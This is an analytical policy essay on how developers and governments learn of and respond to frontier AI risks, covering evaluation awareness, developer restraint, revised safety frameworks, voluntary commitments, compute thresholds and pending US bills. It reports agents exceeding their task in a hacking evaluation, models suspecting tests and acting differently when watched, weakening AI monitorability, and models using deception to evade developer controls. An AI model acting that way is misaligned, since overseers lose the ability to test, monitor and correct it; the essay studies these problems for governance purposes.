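Outside testers have been surprised too. AISI reported in August that agents in one of its hacking evaluations had gone beyond their task. It paused its highest-risk evaluations and resumed most of its testing only after tightening controls on internet access and adding live monitoring (AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026)).

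### Models that suspect a test

Developers learn less from early access if a model behaves differently when it thinks someone is testing it. In 96% of runs in a pre-release test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting differently, so Anthropic has tried to measure how often the suspicion affects behaviour. Investigators use tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the investigators could connect the suspicion to a concrete choice the model made. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema also criticises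 Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how, or how much, the suspicion changed the model's behaviour.

The effect could be large. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 5% of runs when it suspects nothing and in 0.1% when it suspects a test, and that it suspects nothing in real use:

| Share of test runs in which the model suspects a test | Misbehaviour measured in testing | Misbehaviour in real use |
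| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 30% | about 3.5% | 5% |
| 96% | about 0.3% | 5% |

An evaluator could try to avoid the problem by counting only runs in which the model suspected nothing. At a 96% suspicion rate, that would leave 40 of 1,000 runs, with about a 13% chance that none of them would show any misbehaviour. The tasks in those 40 runs might also be unusual.

Test awareness affects everyone who relies on tests, but outsiders have fewer alternatives. A developer can also study the model's internal activity and watch what it does in ordinary work. To monitor that work, developers typically have one AI agent review another's actions and written reasoning, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). AISI warned in May 2026 that this kind of oversight was likely to erode. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence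 & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties this oversight relies on were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

The evidence therefore supports only a modest version of the premise that developers see further. Developers usually learn of a surprise before outsiders do, though they could share that advantage with evaluators. There is little sign that developers can predict surprises, and they sometimes miss the ones already in their records.

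### Models held back

Several developers have recently restrained themselves at some cost. When Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, it published a 244-page account of the model, its first for a model it was not selling (*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*). Limiting access meant giving up revenue, but the company's own staff could still use the model.

In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. This is stronger evidence that a developer will act on the risks it sees than a promise would be, because OpenAI had already paid to train the model. But it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the decision cost it only weeks of sales.

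Anthropic then delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wrote that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay of that length would use up almost half of a three-month lead.

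The delay postpones dangerous capabilities by much less. Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project modelled a median postponement of only two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's research continued during the delay, so the later training run can use whatever its staff learn in that time.

Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that if the company kept this up as AI took over more of the research, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A short wait for every new model can thus achieve more than a single longer pause.

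Lifland's figures measure lost time, but Amodei said the purpose was to improve security and alignment. If Anthropic fixes a serious weakness in those six weeks, the delay may be worth far more than three days. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) argued that the company was also making other sacrifices, such as moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety.

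These examples share a weakness, because the public mostly hears about restraint when a company announces it or a journalist finds out, and may never hear about a worrying result that a company ignored.

### Rewritten safety frameworks

Safety frameworks were supposed to reduce this discretion by committing developers in advance. All three of the best-known developers have since revised theirs:

| Developer | Earlier promise | Later version |
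| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | December 2023: release a model only if its risk is "medium" or lower once safeguards are in place | April 2025: release a highly capable model if safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, and possibly adjust the requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic | September 2023: pause training if the company's safeguards fall behind its models' abilities | February 2026: delay development if Anthropic is leading the race and considers the risk of catastrophe significant, and publish regular risk reports |
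| Google DeepMind | May 2024: watch for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking, biology and AI research | September 2025: also watch for harmful manipulation, and review the safety of some large internal deployments |

Google DeepMind mostly added to its earlier commitments. OpenAI and Anthropic also added some, but both made their restraint depend partly on what rivals do. OpenAI said it would relax a requirement only after confirming that the overall risk had actually changed, and that it would announce the decision publicly. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

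That is a reasonable argument, and it follows the logic of the stag hunt. But accepting it means accepting the point that critics such as Karpf had made. The 2023 promises were valuable because they would bind a company even when competition made restraint difficult, and the revised versions loosen the commitments in that situation.

When Anthropic was about to apply a stricter security standard to a model for the first time, in May 2025, it also narrowed that standard. The revised version no longer required the company to protect the model's weights from sophisticated insiders, such as employees with lasting access to the systems that handle them. The original requirement may have been unrealistic, but a company's commitments don't bind it much if it can change them just before they apply.

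### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven developers also made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to attack their own models to find faults, protect unreleased model weights, reward outsiders who report weaknesses, and publish what their models can and cannot do.

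The most systematic check is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025). They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording, and answered each one for all 16 companies. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that the answer was yes. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-question pairs and agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole team discussed the rest.

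The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple scored lowest at 13.3%. Five of the six companies that signed the White House accord in 2026 were in the study, and they averaged about 71%. The sixth, xAI, had not signed in 2023.

Scores also varied greatly between commitments:

- On marking AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognise them, companies averaged 92.2%. Many got full marks because they make no such models. The eight that do make them averaged 83.9%.
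- On rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses, the average was 34.4%, and half the companies scored zero.
- On protecting model weights, 11 companies scored zero, and the best three met two of the three criteria.

Wang and colleagues give two average scores for protecting weights, 17% and 22.9%. Only the lower one can be right, because if 11 companies scored zero and none of the other five met more than two criteria, the average could not exceed 20.8%.

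Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public safety information with the government, and only they had tested their models for every type of risk listed in the commitments. A regulator that relied on voluntary disclosure would have learned little from the other 14 companies.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, which doesn't prove that the company broke it. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reason not to disclose how it protects its model weights. The scoring was generous in other ways. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. We also can't tell from the scores whether the commitments changed anything, since companies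 might have taken many of the same steps without them. For example, every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps to advertise the models.

Journalists reached similar conclusions with less systematic methods. Wang and colleagues describe an inquiry by *MIT Technology Review* one year after the first companies signed the commitments. It found more progress on searching for faults and marking AI-generated content than on sharing information and reporting publicly. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* also found shortcomings, though several people praised the commitments as quicker and more flexible than legislation.

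Developers therefore act on what they know when the sacrifice is moderate. They have shelved one model, restricted another and delayed a third, and the leading companies kept most of their 2023 promises, as far as the public record shows. There is no public case of a frontier developer giving up its competitive position because of what it found. OpenAI's and Anthropic's revised frameworks suggest that they would be least likely to hold back when a less careful rival was close behind.

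## Can public bodies keep up?

Developers seem least likely to hold back a model when a rival is close behind, and only a government can make all the rivals in its territory hold back together. To do that in time, officials have to learn about a dangerous ability and act before it spreads. Their main attempts so far have taken between ten weeks and more than four years:

| Measure | First proposal | Adoption | Start of the duties | Time from proposal to duties |
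| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act (duties for general-purpose models) | April 2021 | mid-2024 | August 2025 | 52 months |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months |
| President Biden's order on AI | | October 2023 | within months, until Trump revoked it in January 2025 | |
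| President Trump's order on frontier models | May 2026 (leaked draft) | 2 June 2026 | August 2026 (deadline for designing a voluntary review) | about 10 weeks |

### From proposal to force

The European Commission's 2021 proposal dealt mainly with particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, and contained no duties for general-purpose models. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, the EU "scrambled" to change the act, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The final act requires developers of the most powerful models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. If AI time horizons doubled every seven months, they grew about 170-fold between the proposal and the start of these duties. The Commission could not fine developers for breaking the rules until August 2026.

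California moved faster on its second attempt to regulate AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first bill, SB 1047, in 2024. That bill would have made developers liable for some harms, and State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote it, left liability out of the second bill, SB 53. He added transparency requirements to SB 53 in July 2025 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), and they were in force less than six months later. New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025 that would have barred some dangerous releases, but the governor negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law.

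What officials learn from these laws depends on what developers must report. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the two state laws with a federal draft from June 2026. The state laws generally count a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes actual harm, such as an injury. They also cover models that use deception to evade their developer's controls. The federal draft covered any loss of control but left out deception. A developer whose model broke into another company's systems without hurting anyone might therefore have to report it under the federal draft but not under the state laws.

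Executive orders are quicker than laws because they need no vote, but the next president can cancel them just as quickly. Biden's order required developers of powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Trump revoked it less than 15 months later, on his first day back in office, and his administration called the order's requirements "unnecessarily burdensome" (PPC Land (2026)).

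### The voluntary review

Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April, changed the administration's position. Officials had dismissed AI's national security risks for months before the announcement, according to Bullock (2026) in *Congress Should Do Something*. On 2 June, Trump signed an order that restored a voluntary form of early government access.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order printed in the Federal Register, sets out a three-step procedure. First, agencies design classified tests of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and defence, decides which models are "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Finally, the developer and the government choose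 those partners together. The order rules out using this procedure to create a compulsory licence.

An earlier draft of the order had asked for a 90-day review. Trump shelved it after companies complained of overregulation, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) calls the signed text nearly identical to the leaked draft, so the shorter review was probably the main concession. That change could matter a great deal. Anthropic noticed Mythos Preview's most concerning behaviour only after its staff had begun using the model for ordinary work, and government testers are less likely to see such behaviour in 30 days than in 90. The procedure also selects models only for their hacking ability, so it could miss one that was dangerous mainly because of its knowledge of biology.

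Analysts disagree about how much it matters that the review is voluntary. Craig McDonogh, a consultant quoted by PPC Land, expects careful companies to take part and careless ones to decline without consequences. Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, expects the leading American companies to cooperate, if only to avoid stricter rules. By December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described a proposal for compulsory approval as "in effect formalizing" what the administration already did.

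The administration kept the details of the review secret, so outsiders could not easily judge it. On 9 September, 28 organisations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress, asked Trump to publish them. In a letter released by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they argued that a government with first access to a model also has the power to deny it to the public, and should have to explain how it uses that power. They feared that rules known only to the largest companies would disadvantage smaller developers. They also pointed out that Congress was trying to write a law on the same subject without seeing the existing system.

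The signatories accepted that some parts might have to stay confidential. Secrecy is easy to justify for test questions, but much harder to justify for how long a review lasts, who makes the decision, or what happens when a model does badly.

### Compute thresholds

Legislators have to decide which models a law will cover before anyone knows what those models can do, and most have used training compute as the criterion. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. California and New York set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>, as Biden's executive order did for most models.

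Training compute is a convenient measure because a developer can calculate it in advance. By the usual approximation, training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion operations, or 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is above the European threshold and below the American one. Compute also gives a rough idea of a model's general strength when its particular abilities are unknown. A high threshold spares universities and small companies, which can't afford training runs that large.

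A compute threshold becomes less accurate as training methods improve. MIRI's researchers used an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations today could have an equal next year that takes about 7 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is below the American threshold. In three years, an equal model would take about 7 × 10<sup>24</sup> and fall below the European threshold too.

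Developers and users can also improve results by using more compute when they run a model, either by letting it reason for longer or by having it make many attempts and keeping the best. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task 5% of the time and can check whether it has succeeded. With 50 independent attempts, it has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. The compute used for those attempts would not count towards a threshold based on training compute.

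A fixed compute threshold can end up covering too much, because cheaper chips will bring many ordinary models over it. Legislators could keep raising the threshold to exclude these models, but it would then miss powerful models trained more efficiently. Lowering it to include those would mean regulating far more companies.

American legislators have tried to fix some of these problems. The June draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), kept the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> but counted later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, on which companies now spend much more. But it applied only to companies with more than $50 million in annual revenue, so it would have exempted a start-up that had raised billions from investors but had nothing yet to sell. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) describes a July version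 that covers any company that trains such a model and places additional duties on those that spend the most on AI development. Neither version counts the compute used to run a finished model.

The NSA's classified tests measure a dangerous ability more directly than compute does, but they need a model to test. A law could use compute to decide which developers must let testers in before training ends, and test results to decide what those developers may do next. An outdated compute threshold would then cause some unnecessary testing or leave some models untested, but it would not by itself block a release.

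### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on frontier AI. Hashim and colleagues explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones. Unlike the June draft, none would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
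| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main sponsors | Representative Lori Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Stage | Revision of a July bill | New bill | Discussion draft |
| Who tests the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main control | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before any advanced model's release | Government safety standards, and power to block a release |
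| Limits on the pace of progress | No | No | The regulator could set them |

The SAFE AI Act would address the largest gap in release-based regulation, because evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before it sold them. The regulator could also require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grew, or to keep people closely involved in AI research. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would let the regulator ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable if their models took unintended actions that harmed outsiders.

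The FRONTIER Act relies more on information. According to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, the June draft it grew out of would have had licensed private auditors look for critical incidents and allowed fines of $1 million per violation. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $1 million about every ten minutes, so the fines would deter it only if there were many violations or the publicity hurt more than the money. The industry group NetChoice objected that the audits could expose trade secrets.

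The SAFE AI Act's main weakness is delay, because most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the leading models' horizons would be 32 times as long by then, rising from METR's 27 hours to about 860 hours, or five months of full-time work. If they double every seven months, horizons would be about six times as long, or about 160 hours, which is four weeks of work.

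Some delay is reasonable, since the regulator would have to hire people and write standards. The Commerce Secretary would also get emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately. But the evaluators who could tell the secretary which model to halt might not yet be in place. Congress could reduce this problem by giving evaluators access in the first few months and letting the other duties start later.

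None of these bills is likely to become law soon. Any that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them after Democrats take control. Clearing committee doesn't guarantee a vote either. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September.

### Government testers

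Any of these systems would need officials who understand frontier models. Britain and the United States set up institutes for this in 2023. Britain's became AISI, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department.

Both have produced information that the public would otherwise have lacked. AISI has run hacking tests since 2023, so it could show that Mythos Preview's success followed several years of rapid progress. In July 2025, CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that uses a computer for the customer. An attacker could have combined them with another weakness to take over the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one working day. In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the American government assess their models before release.

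These successes depended on the companies' cooperation. The British government created AISI without legal power to demand a model, and CAISI's agreements are voluntary too. CAISI is also easy to abolish because it exists only by decision of the Commerce Secretary. The June draft would have given it a basis in law.

A law requiring testing would not be enough without more staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a testing requirement has force only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity", since CAISI would have to keep pace with every frontier release. It adds that because there are only about five frontier companies, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private auditors. But the government has had trouble hiring. Defense One reports that the Tech Force, a programme launched in December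 2025 to recruit technical staff, had taken on only ten people by late May. PPC Land notes that the government had cut its cybersecurity workforce substantially over the previous year and a half.

Testers also need to measure the right capabilities. A bill co-led by Rep. Whitesides's office would have CAISI track how far AI systems can research and develop their successors without human help. The bill responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to help develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development. If the tracking worked, officials would no longer have to infer from public models how much AI was speeding up its own development.

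### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Even a well-informed government may want something other than safety from a developer. The American military is a large customer for AI, and in May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight leading companies to use their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

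Three months earlier, the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for refusing to drop terms that prohibited the use of its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk to national security, a designation that keeps a supplier's products out of defence work.

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. It argued that elected officials and military commanders, not a supplier, should decide how the country defends itself, and that a company able to alter its model might interfere at a critical moment. Anthropic replied that current models were too unreliable to choose and attack targets without human control. It also argued that surveillance law had not kept up with AI, which can assemble a detailed picture of a person's life from scattered data that is legal to buy.

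Anthropic sued. PPC Land reports that a federal judge blocked the designation in March on the grounds that it was retaliation for speech protected by the First Amendment, but the ruling did not end the dispute.

The Pentagon's objection to a supplier that can alter its model is a problem for AI safety, because a developer has to be able to change or withdraw a model when something unexpected happens. If this ability makes the company a risky supplier, the government's interest as a customer conflicts with the public's interest in having someone able to stop a dangerous model. The Pentagon had a reasonable point about authority, since nobody elected Anthropic to decide which weapons the country should have. But if the government could also have refused to license Claude, it would have had much more power to make the company give in.

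The American government's interests also affect what the law covers and what other countries can learn. The June draft's definition of catastrophic risk excluded risks from the federal government's lawful activities. People who spoke to CNBC said the European Commission needed Washington's permission to access Mythos. PPC Land reports that the American government generally opposed sharing the model with other governments because it wanted to keep its lead in AI. The Commission announced an agreement on 1 June, about two months after Anthropic announced the model.

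### Public bodies that acted fast

Public bodies can act much faster when they already have the power to do so. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy information and a way for people to object to the use of their data. No new law was needed, because existing privacy rules applied to ChatGPT and allowed the authority to issue urgent orders.

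The White House has also moved quickly in 2026. Trump signed the June order within two months of Mythos Preview's announcement. He signed the accord with AI companies on 29 September, and his task force had adopted a charter by mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December, the task force's chairs and company leaders set deadlines for four of the accord's main goals, including hiring outside safety auditors by the end of the month, three months after the accord was signed (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*).

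The administration gained some of this speed by not forcing companies to act. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. A company that misses the December deadline would break its promise without breaking the law, whereas the Italian authority could have fined OpenAI for ignoring its order.

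Congress can move quickly too, at least at first. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that the FRONTIER Act went from a 269-page discussion draft to a bill with sponsors from both parties in seven weeks. The House then did not vote on it for more than four months, long enough for time horizons to more than double at METR's latest rate.
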